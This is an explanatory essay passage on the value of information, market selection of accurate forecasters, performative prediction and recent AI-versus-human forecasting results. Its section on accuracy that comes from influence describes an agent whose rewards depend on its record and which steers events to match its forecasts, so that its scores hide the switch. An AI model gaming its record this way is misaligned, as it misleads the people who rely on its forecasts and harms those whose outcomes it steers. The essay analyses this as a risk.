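units. At 60 percent accuracy, she wins 20 units in 100 rounds before he starts tossing his coin. At 51 percent, she wins 200 units, although she needs 10,000 rounds to do it. A good predictor may therefore gain more in the long run by using only part of her ability. In the Second World War, British commanders who had read encrypted German messages often sent a spotter plane before they attacked a supply ship, so that the Germans would blame the plane.

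Randomness gives less protection when some choices are better than others. Suppose a smuggler can take a short road, where a successful trip earns 3 units, or a long one, where it earns 1. A customs officer can guard one road, and the smuggler gets nothing if he meets her. If she can predict his choice, he always gets nothing. If she can't, he does best by choosing at random and taking the short road a quarter of the time. He then earns an average of 0.75 units whichever road she guards, compared with 3 if there were no officer. In chess, random moves are no defence, because the opponent sees each move before she replies and most random moves are bad.

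### Losing by being known to know

Ignorance can also protect an agent, as in this game adapted from Martin Osborne's textbook *An Introduction to Game Theory*. A landowner can farm his orchard himself, which earns him 1 unit, or rent it to a tenant. If the tenant shares the harvest honestly, each of them gets 2 units. She could also hide all of it in one of two barns, leaving the landowner with nothing. A tax inspector will toss a coin to choose which barn to search. If he finds the harvest, he confiscates it. Otherwise, the tenant keeps 3 units.

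If she doesn't know which barn the inspector will search, hiding the harvest earns her 1.5 units on average, while being honest earns her 2. The landowner can work out that she will be honest, so he lets her have the orchard. If she learns the inspector's plan and the landowner knows she has learned it, he expects her to cheat. He then farms the orchard himself and she gets nothing, which leaves her 2 units worse off. If she had learned the plan secretly, she would have gained 1 unit. She could also avoid the loss if she were able to make a binding promise to ignore what she knew.

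Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility, does not cover this case because it assumes that the rest of the world stays the same when the agent learns something. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* explains that competitors are part of an agent's environment and may change their behaviour when the agent investigates another part of it. According to *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), it may also be unclear how much the information is worth. A game can have several equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A change in what one player knows can alter the number of equilibria, so the value of the information may depend on which equilibrium with it we compare to which equilibrium without it.

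Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that we should treat being informed and being uninformed as possibilities within one larger game, and that comparing the equilibria of two separate games is a mistake. He proves that in the larger game, a player can't be worse off at equilibrium if their information improves while everyone else's stays the same.

In the orchard example, suppose the tenant learns the inspector's plan with probability $x$ and the landowner can't tell whether she has. If he lets the orchard, he gets 2 when she is uninformed and nothing when she is informed, so he lets it when $2(1-x) > 1$, which means $x$ is below one half. She then gets 3 if she is informed and 2 if she isn't. When $x$ is above one half, she gets nothing either way. Learning the plan therefore never hurts her for a given $x$, but a reputation for finding things out can hurt her.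 If $x$ rises from 40 to 60 percent, she loses the orchard whether or not she knows the plan.

The orchard is valuable to both players, and the tenant loses because the landowner can withdraw from the deal. In a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, information can't reduce the average result that its holder can guarantee, because she can ignore it and her opponent has no cooperation to withdraw. Information also can't hurt people with identical goals who can agree on a joint plan. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a general class of games in which more information benefits all the players. Blackwell's comparison of experiments, which concerns a single decision-maker, is a special case.

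A person outside a game can also gain power from information. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies a "maven" who knows something that matters to the players. It measures how far he can manipulate the game by the set of outcomes he could make the only equilibrium by telling the players what he knows. In the orchard game, a maven who knew the inspector's plan could threaten to tell the tenant in front of the landowner. She should be willing to pay him almost 2 units to keep quiet.

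### Early news and lost insurance

Public news can hurt everyone. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows this for people who want to insure each other. Suppose one farmer harvests 144 sacks in a wet year and 16 in a dry one, while her neighbour's harvests are the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If they agree in advance to pool their harvests and split them equally, each gets 80 sacks whatever the weather. But if someone announces the year's weather before they agree, the farmer who will harvest 144 sacks will refuse to share.

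Each farmer then faces an even chance of 144 sacks or 16. If a farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks, the gamble's expected utility is $(12+4)/2=8$, the same as that of 64 sacks for certain. Each farmer would therefore give up as many as 16 sacks to stop a perfect forecaster from announcing the weather before they sign the agreement. If they have already signed, the announcement does no harm, and it could help if they still have time to plant something that suits the weather. Hirshleifer thinks that in practice people have usually traded before the news arrives.

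A forecast can be very valuable to the only person who has it, even when it's worth nothing to the group as a whole. In Hirshleifer's main example, many identical people each own 100 units of corn now. Next year each will have 200 units if state *a* occurs (a 60 percent probability) and 80 units if state *b* occurs. People can trade claims to next year's corn, with a claim to one unit in state *a* trading for 0.3 units of present corn and a claim to one unit in state *b* trading for 0.5.

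If one person secretly learns that state *a* will occur, she can sell her claims for state *b*, which only she knows to be worthless, for 40 units. She uses these to buy about 133 more units in state *a*, so she will have 333 instead of 200. Her gain comes from the people who bought the worthless claims. If everyone learns the same thing, prices change immediately and everyone ends up with the corn they already had.

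Hirshleifer then lets everyone give up 1 unit of corn now to grow either 25 more units in state *a* or 24 more in state *b*. At market prices, the 25 units in *a* are worth 7.5 and the 24 units in *b* are worth 12. The person who knows that *a* will occur still invests in *b*, because she can sell claims to a harvest she knows will never exist. Her foresight makes her richer without making the economy more productive. If the forecast had been public, everyone would have invested in *a* instead and harvested the extra 25 units.

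Even a forecaster with a large advantage may not be able to profit from it. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin, a machine that cleans raw cotton, in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce the patent, with little success. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney was also the first person who could have predicted the gin's effects on the price of cotton, cotton land and sites along shipping routes. But a speculator can stake only what he owns, and may struggle to sell a forecast because anyone can claim to have one. Whitney also faced the risk that something else would push cotton prices the other way.

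### How markets reward accurate beliefs

Economists have studied the link between accurate beliefs and resources most thoroughly in markets. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who consistently forecast better than average would accumulate wealth and pull prices towards the true values of assets (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). Economists call this the market selection hypothesis.

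Suppose two traders meet in a market that sells one contract paying out if the next season is wet and another paying out if it is dry. The true chance of a wet season is 0.6. One trader believes it is 0.6 and the other believes it is 0.5. Both have logarithmic utility, so each divides her savings between the contracts in proportion to her own probabilities, like Kelly's gambler. They pay the same prices, which cancel out when we compare their wealth. In a wet season, the accurate trader's wealth relative to her rival's is multiplied by $0.6/0.5=1.2$, and in a dry season by $0.4/0.5=0.8$. On average, the base-two logarithm of the ratio rises each season by

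$$0.6\log_2 1.2+0.4\log_2 0.8\approx0.029$$

The ratio therefore doubles about every 34 seasons, as the gambler's capital does when he is right 60 percent of the time. Because of luck, the accurate trader still has about one chance in four of being behind after 34 seasons.

If the two traders start with equal wealth, the ratio of their wealth at any later time is the probability one gave to the actual sequence of seasons divided by the probability the other gave to it. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture, explains that likelihood ratios like this one underlie the more general theorems. The price of the wet contract is the average of the two traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 0.55 and approaches 0.6 as the accurate trader grows richer. Once she owns nearly everything, the market's forecasts are almost as good as hers, and the other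 trader has little money left for her to win.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proves a version of this for traders who choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper most, and the market drives out those who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extend the result to any economy with bounded total resources in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. Complete markets, which offer a contract for every possible event, guarantee the second condition. In these economies, whether a trader keeps a share of the wealth in the long run depends only on her beliefs and patience, not on her attitude to risk.

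This happens because traders with different beliefs expect different long-run histories. Someone who is certain that half of all seasons are wet considers a future in which 60 percent are wet practically impossible, so she will sell her claim to wealth in that future for very little. The accurate trader buys the claim and receives the wealth when 60 percent of seasons turn out to be wet.

If the rival is nearly as accurate, winning can take a very long time. For example, if the true chance of a wet season is 0.6 and the rival believes it is 0.58, the accurate trader needs about 840 seasons to double her wealth relative to the rival's.

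She also gains much less from a rival who learns, because an advantage in prediction compounds at a steady rate only while rivals keep making the same mistakes. Suppose the rival starts out thinking that every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and updates her estimate correctly after each season. After 10,000 seasons, the trader who knew the chance from the beginning typically has about 65 times as much as the learner. That ratio grows with the square root of the number of seasons, so increasing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many seasons. Against someone who kept believing in 0.5, she would have about $10^{87}$ times as much after the same 10,000 seasons. Blume and Easley prove more generally that traders who are certain of something false lose to those who learn the truth, and that learners who had less to learn do better in the long run.

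### When the better forecaster does not win

These theorems assume equal patience, and even a small difference in patience can matter more than accuracy. A trader with logarithmic utility spends a fixed share of her wealth each season. Suppose the accurate trader spends 3 percent and her rival, who believes in 0.5, spends 1 percent. The extra spending slows the growth of her wealth relative to her rival's by about 0.0294 bits a season. Her better forecasts add only 0.0290 bits, so in the long run the rival ends up with everything.

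Incomplete markets can have a similar effect. In examples from Blume and Easley, some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Traders with accurate beliefs see that it's a poor investment, but no contract lets them bet freely against the optimists. Their best choice is to spend more now and save less, so they gradually lose their share of the market.

Traders may also die before they can profit from better predictions. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market that new people keep entering, where this happens to those with the most accurate beliefs. In the model, the rich, who were right in the past, set prices.

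Some errors can make people richer. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) shows that investors who misjudge how risky assets are can earn higher expected returns than rational investors, and can eventually hold a large share of all wealth with a probability close to one.

For example, suppose shares return 5 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 20 percent. A cautious investor who judges the risk correctly might put 31 percent of her wealth into shares, and her wealth then grows about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than the safe asset. An equally cautious investor who thinks the variance is half its true size puts in 62 percent, and his wealth grows 2.3 points faster. The gambler who overestimated her accuracy went broke because she was already staking as much as she safely could. The second investor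 would otherwise have put in so little that his mistake moved him closer to the amount that gives the highest growth. He has more money in the long run, but his decision is worse by his own standards because he is taking more risk than he would choose if he understood it.

Blume and Easley object that De Long and colleagues treat prices as fixed, so the investors in their model do not really trade with each other. If overconfident investors came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed traders might be able to exploit those mistakes.

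*Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) finds that less accurate investors can survive even when prices do respond. In the standard theory, one number determines both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. Borovička lets the two vary separately. An optimist holds more of the risky asset and earns more for bearing the risk. If he is willing enough to postpone spending, he also saves more, because he expects high returns. These effects can outweigh what he loses by being wrong.

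QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* gives formulas for who survives. Suppose total income has a volatility of 2 percent a year, and everyone has a risk aversion of 5 and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (willingness to postpone spending) of 1.5. Someone who overestimates yearly growth by 0.2 percentage points eventually owns almost everything, while a rival with exactly correct beliefs loses out. If the overestimate is 0.5 points, both survive. Someone who underestimates growth by 0.2 points does not survive, so the direction of an error matters more than its size in this economy. Borovička reports that less accurate agents dominate or survive across broad ranges of plausible parameter values.

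Better-informed traders have no advantage if prices fully reveal what they know, because everyone else can then learn it from prices for free. Blume and Easley cite work by Emanuela Sciubba showing that when traders have to pay for information, those who don't buy it don't necessarily disappear from the market.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts change the event they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. For example, if a traffic app predicts a long delay on a bridge, drivers avoid the bridge and the delay shrinks.

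Let $\theta$ be a predictive model and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results when people act on its predictions. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a case $Z$, its performative risk is

$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

The model makes the predictions and also affects the data that will test them. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that an optimal model's risk is never higher than a stable model's. It can be lower, because a forecaster can reduce risk by changing the data as well as by fitting them.

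Suppose a well-known analyst publishes the probability $f$ that a struggling bank will fail. Her readers withdraw their money if she worries them, so the true chance of failure becomes

$$p(f)=0.2+0.6f$$

If she says 0.2, the chance rises to 0.32. If she says 0.32 about the next such bank, the chance is 0.39. By correcting her forecast each time to match what happened, she approaches 0.5. That forecast is stable, and also perfectly calibrated, because half of the banks she rates at 0.5 do fail. But her average Brier score for a forecast of $f$ is

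$$(1-p)f^2+p(1-f)^2=0.2+0.2f-0.2f^2$$

which is 0.25 at the stable forecast, the worst score she could get. If she always said 0, only 20 percent of the banks would fail and her score would be 0.20. If she always said 1, 80 percent would fail, and her score would also be 0.20. She can therefore improve her score by calming depositors or frightening them, without learning anything more about banks. The score gives her no reason to prefer one to the other, but depositors and shareholders would care a great deal.

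If she had more influence, so that depositors always emptied a bank when she said 1 and always stayed when she said 0, every forecast would come true. She would have perfect calibration and a Brier score of zero even if she chose her forecasts by tossing a coin. Someone who saw only her record might get the causation backwards and conclude that her accuracy had made her powerful.

A forecaster who keeps correcting her forecasts, without trying to steer the outcome, may never reach a stable forecast. Suppose the delay on the bridge is 30 minutes minus 1.5 minutes for every minute of delay that the app predicts. A forecast of 12 minutes would come true. But if the app predicts 13, the delay is 10.5 minutes. If it then predicts 10.5, the delay is 14.25, and the errors keep growing as long as the app predicts the last delay. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point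 with nearly the lowest possible loss under certain conditions, including that the model has little influence on the data.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that retraining can also settle when the model's influence is arbitrarily strong. He assumes that the data contain what he calls a stable signal and that the training is suitably regularised, which means that it penalises extreme models. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, also reports conditions under which several models that retrain at the same time reach stable points together.

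### Accuracy that comes from influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure how far a firm can steer people. Let $z(u)$ be the data that a participant $u$ produces now, and $z_f(u)$ the data that the same person would produce if the firm took action $f$. The firm's performative power is the largest average change that any of its possible actions $\mathcal F$ could cause among the participants $\mathcal U$:

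$$P=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal U|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}\left(z(u),z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

where dist is a measure of how different two sets of data are. If $P$ is small, they prove, the firm can do no better than ordinary learning from the data it already observes. A firm with a large $P$ can also steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable.

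A firm's power over its users depends heavily on how many firms it competes with. In a simple market model, Hardt and his co-authors find that a monopoly can have substantial performative power, especially if it can treat each user differently. That power is limited by how much effort users will put into changing their behaviour to suit the firm. When two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, competition can reduce the power of each to zero, because users can leave. This can happen even if both firms have the same data and forecasting skill as the monopoly, so forecasting skill does not explain the difference.

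Influencing the outcome can also make a good forecaster look less accurate. A doctor who warns a patient of a high risk of a heart attack hopes to prevent it. If the patient takes the warning seriously and stays healthy, the doctor's Brier score gets worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes between wanting an accurate prediction and wanting to influence the outcome. An agent that cares about outcomes may accept a worse record. But if its rewards depend on its record, it has a reason to make events match its forecasts.

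Accuracy can lead to influence too. The bank analyst's readers act on her forecasts because they trust her, and in some of the models that *Performative Prediction* surveys, inaccurate predictions reduce trust. A forecaster who earned a following through skill could later keep up her record by steering outcomes toward her forecasts, and her scores might not show when she switched.

Sealing forecasts until the event is over removes this kind of influence. If depositors react to the analyst's silence as they would to a forecast of 0, a bank's chance of failure stays at 0.2. She can then write down 0.2 and score 0.16, better than she could with any published forecast. But sealed forecasts can't help depositors decide whether to withdraw their money, and an analyst with large deposits of her own could still cause a bank to fail by withdrawing them.

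## Do better forecasters gain more in practice?

Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid the problem of forecasters influencing outcomes, because entrants forecast events they can hardly affect, such as foreign elections. The best-known tournament began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, had five university groups compete to forecast world politics. The questions, such as whether a named leader would leave office by a certain date, had definite answers and deadlines. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead.

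### How much better the best forecasters are

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the project's first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They randomly assigned volunteers to take a short course in probability, practise thinking through scenarios, or have no training. The probability course taught volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Volunteers were also randomly assigned to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to work in teams. Probability training and teamwork each improved accuracy. After the first year, the researchers put the most accurate 2 percent of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams.

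In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner report that this group had a Brier score of 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for everyone else. The tournament added the squared errors for both answers to a yes-or-no question, which doubles the score, so these equal 0.125 and 0.185 on the 0-to-1 scale. A well-calibrated forecaster who was equally confident about every answer would get the first score by being right about 85 percent of the time, and the second by being right about 75 percent of the time. Forecasts like these would be worth about 1.1 and 0.5 units a season to the farmer choosing a crop.

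First-year scores overstate the superforecasters' skill, because the researchers picked them for those scores and some of them had been lucky. Their lead would have shrunk the next year if it had come mainly from luck, but it grew. About 70 percent of them stayed in the top 2 percent from one year to the next. Some of the growth came from working in elite teams, where they became about 50 percent more accurate. The later results therefore measure the combined effect of talent and good conditions, so we can't use them to determine how much talent contributes by itself.

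Tetlock and Gardner also report that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an event than other forecasters were at 100 days. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues for a larger difference, 300 days against 60. That comparison covers only one part of accuracy, which is how well forecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not.

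Much less is known about forecasts over years and decades. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which would change their borders. Nuclear status and borders both change slowly, so these questions were easier than most long-range ones. Better evidence will take a long time to collect, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) observes that scientists don't want to wait fifty years for the results of an experiment.

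### When accurate forecasts improve results

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana have to plant before they know the weather, and their growing season depends on when the monsoon arrives. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in 250 villages there. Farmers in some of the villages received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival several weeks ahead, in time to change their plans. The researchers had already asked the farmers when they expected the rains, so they knew whether the forecast was good or bad news for each farmer.

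Farmers who got bad news planted about a fifth less land than similar farmers without the forecast. Those who got good news spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. These reactions partly cancel out, so a study comparing only averages for farmers with and without the forecast could have concluded that forecasts hardly matter.

The trial is stronger evidence that forecasts change decisions than that they raise incomes. Harvests and prices vary widely between farms, and one season provides only one sample of the weather. A farmer who sensibly planted less because of a forecast might still have earned more that year by ignoring it.

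In Wisconsin, accurate predictions had a less certain effect. The state's schools use a system that scores each pupil's risk of dropping out and labels it low, moderate or high. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly ten years of the system's results and found that it sorted pupils accurately by risk. To estimate the labels' effect, they compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off, who were much alike apart from their labels. The high-risk label may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

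They also question whether schools need individual predictions. High-risk pupils are concentrated in certain schools and districts, and they argue that the state could target help just as efficiently based only on where pupils study, even if the individual predictions were very accurate and the help worked. A teacher also can't tell from a label what would keep a pupil in school.

*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares the gains from better predictions with the gains from helping more people. Suppose 100 of a district's 1,000 pupils will drop out without help. The district can pay for 50 pupils to see a counsellor, and counselling keeps one in five would-be dropouts in school. If 30 of the 50 pupils it picks are would-be dropouts, counselling saves 6 of them. With perfect predictions, all 50 would be would-be dropouts, and counselling would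 save 10. Doubling the number of places would also save 10 if the next 50 pupils on the district's existing list include 20 would-be dropouts. Doubling the counsellors' success rate with the original 50 places would save 12.

A simple statistical model shows when each improvement is worth more. Suppose that the benefit people would get from some kind of help, minus its cost, follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An agency helps the share $\alpha$ of people with the highest predicted benefit, and its predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with the true benefit. The total gain, divided by the whole population, is

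$$G=\rho\,\varphi(z)$$

where $z$ is the point on the bell curve with a share $\alpha$ of people above it, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve there. Raising the correlation by 0.01 adds $0.01\,\varphi(z)$ to the gain, and helping one more percent of the population adds about $0.01\,\rho z$. More places are therefore worth more than better predictions if $\rho$ is above $\varphi(z)/z$.

| Share of people the agency can help | Correlation above which more places are worth more |
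|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.66 |
| 40% | never |

An agency that can help only one person in twenty should usually find room for more people before it improves its predictions, even if those predictions are poor. Once an agency can help four in ten, it gains more from choosing better whom to help. This assumes that the two improvements cost the same, and in practice better software may be much cheaper than more counsellors. But an agent with very few resources can act on only a few of its forecasts, so it may gain little from making them more accurate.

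### Cognitive skill and long-term strategy

The farmers and schools were forecasting months or a few years ahead. Running a large company or a country involves predicting how large numbers of people will respond to each other over much longer periods. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argue that greater cognitive skill brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows. They argue that sophisticated models beat simple ones by a wide margin over short horizons. Further ahead, chaos and the number of people involved make events so uncertain that nobody can do better than a few rules of thumb, which take only limited skill to follow.

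They distinguish work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies that nobody can judge with confidence until the results are known. They expect AI to be far better than people at the first kind. For strategy, they imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm that AI runs entirely. They doubt the AI-run firm would have much of an advantage, because the human executive could use AI for all the shorter tasks.

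Their evidence from human careers comes from the tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. An average score of zero in this table means that people in the job scored the same as the general population:

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
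| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but have lower average scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of the population, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

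However, the heads of larger firms score higher than the heads of small firms, even though larger firms presumably need longer plans that involve more people. The comparison between leaders and professionals also depends heavily on doctors, since the heads of large firms score almost the same as lawyers and judges.

More fundamentally, we can't infer how much a skill helps people do a job from their scores, because the scores also depend on how people are selected. Medical schools select applicants largely by examinations, which resemble the army's test. Company boards also look for charisma, energy and experience. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma could produce the Swedish figures even if intelligence helps chief executives.

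This effect can be large. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on 16 unrelated traits, and boards choose from the top 0.1 percent of the population on the total. Their choices will average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only about $3.4/\sqrt{16}$, or 0.85, on each trait, which is the score of the heads of large firms. One more standard deviation of intelligence would still help the firm as much as one more of any other trait, and could be worth a great deal of money to a company with billions in revenue.

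Barak and Edelman think it unlikely that companies would do better if they hired cleverer executives, because executives are paid so much that firms have a strong incentive to choose well. But they also write that judging chief executives is controversial and that people who succeed at one firm often fail at a similar one. If boards can't easily tell who has done the job well, they may not know which skills matter, even when they pay highly for them.

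The army test is also a poor measure of forecasting ability, because a group can be exceptionally good at prediction without scoring in the top 0.1 percent on a test. According to Tetlock and Gardner, superforecasters, the best forecasters in the tournament, scored higher on intelligence tests than about 80 percent of the population. That puts them roughly 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, about as far above average as the heads of large Swedish firms.

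AI Impacts accepts part of the argument but thinks its conclusion goes too far. It is hard to find good rules of thumb for a chaotic system and to know when to use them, so the skill needed for the best possible performance doesn't have to fall with the horizon. The benefit of each additional bit of intelligence does fall, which makes a superior strategist's advantage smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

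A small advantage can decide a contest with thousands of rounds, as it did for the gambler. Strategic decisions are much rarer. Suppose two chief executives each make ten major decisions, and one is right 55 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The better one will make more correct decisions only about half the time and fewer about a third of the time, and otherwise they will tie. This supports Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-term strategy, but the result depends on the small number of decisions as well as their difficulty. A strategist who could break a ten-year plan into hundreds of smaller choices, and learn from each, would have more chances to benefit from her skill.

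### AI forecasters against the best people

Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from people, whose abilities differ within a limited range. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They argued that these events have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove, and that people are already close to that limit.

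At the time, AI systems were well behind. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Period | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
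| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025 was far too large to be luck. A year later it had nearly disappeared. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a *p*-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, so the results show no sign of a difference between the teams. But a gap that small with a *p*-value that high implies a margin of error of about 6 points in each direction, so either team could have a real lead of several points. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

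The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above them on market questions. The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with a tie than with a win for AI.

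Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters had made their forecasts two years earlier, in July 2024. They had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although their accuracy comes from discussion and updating. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament project, sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome. But the objection matters for testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about teams.

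For each market question, forecasters on ForecastBench also see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and a system can do well by staying close to it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, calculates what a forecaster would score by copying the price. On the benchmark's scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50 percent scores 50:

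| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI models that don't see the price | 51.5 |
| The same models when they see the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The ordinary models hardly did better than guessing 50 percent every time when they weren't given the price. Even when they had it, they scored lower than if they had copied it. Of 527 forecasters with enough results to test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to demonstrably beating it, and even their leads could be due to chance once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The two also answered different questions, and the superforecasters' score is based on 57 market questions from 2024.

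On 5 September 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of people and bots had spent four months forecasting things like the price of oil and whether American states would restrict data centres. Other bots came second and fifth. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026).

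A single cup is weak evidence about skill because it has only about fifty questions. The AI company Preseen's bot came third in the spring, but partway through the summer competition the company was around fortieth. Hindustan Times adds that the human entrants may not be the best in the world and that the cup does not test forecasts over several years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares the recent AI successes to exhibition matches.

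Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, since its fairest test, against the Metaculus professionals, ended in a tie. Their explanation that people are near the limit of what anyone can predict has less support. AI could have tied because it has reached that limit, or because it is passing the human level as it continues to improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts that the next year or two will show which is happening.

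Some evidence already suggests that forecasts can be improved. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the consensus in busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better forecasts than the consensus alone, so the market forecasts could have been more accurate. Teamwork and training also made the Good Judgment Project's volunteers more accurate, so most people had been well short of any limit on accuracy. We can't tell from either result how far the best teams are from that limit.

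Most of these tests measure forecasts of what will happen as things stand. An agent choosing between actions needs conditional forecasts, and even those can mislead. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a party may be more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad. A forecaster could correctly predict a weak economy if the party wins, even though its victory would not harm the economy. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. The institute's researchers are using a computer strategy game to measure causal forecasting directly, since they can go back to a saved position, change one thing and play on many times.

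### Do AI forecasters make money?

Prediction markets offer a direct test of whether better forecasters make more money. A trader can profit without being more accurate than the market on average, because she can choose to bet only when she thinks the price is wrong. FutureSearch, the company whose bot came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, bets this way on Kalshi. It started with \$100,000 in June 2026 and had gained 6 percent by September. That is about \$6,000, more than the cup's whole prize fund of \$5,000, but a gain of that size over three months could easily be luck.

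One of Preseen's developers did far better, turning \$35 into \$1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Kelly's gambler would typically match this 55,000-fold increase in about 2,200 bets, or roughly ten a day, if he were right only 55 percent of the time. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week, whereas a person might need hours of research to find each good bet. Speed and diligence may therefore explain much of the profit, even if the AI's individual forecasts are no better than an expert's.

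A trader chosen in advance would be unlikely to gain this much by luck. Someone with no edge has at most one chance in 55,000 of multiplying her money 55,000 times, because her wealth does not grow on average. But we know about this trader because he had the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and traders who lose their \$35 rarely tell anyone. If a million people with no edge had each tried this, as many as 18 could have succeeded.

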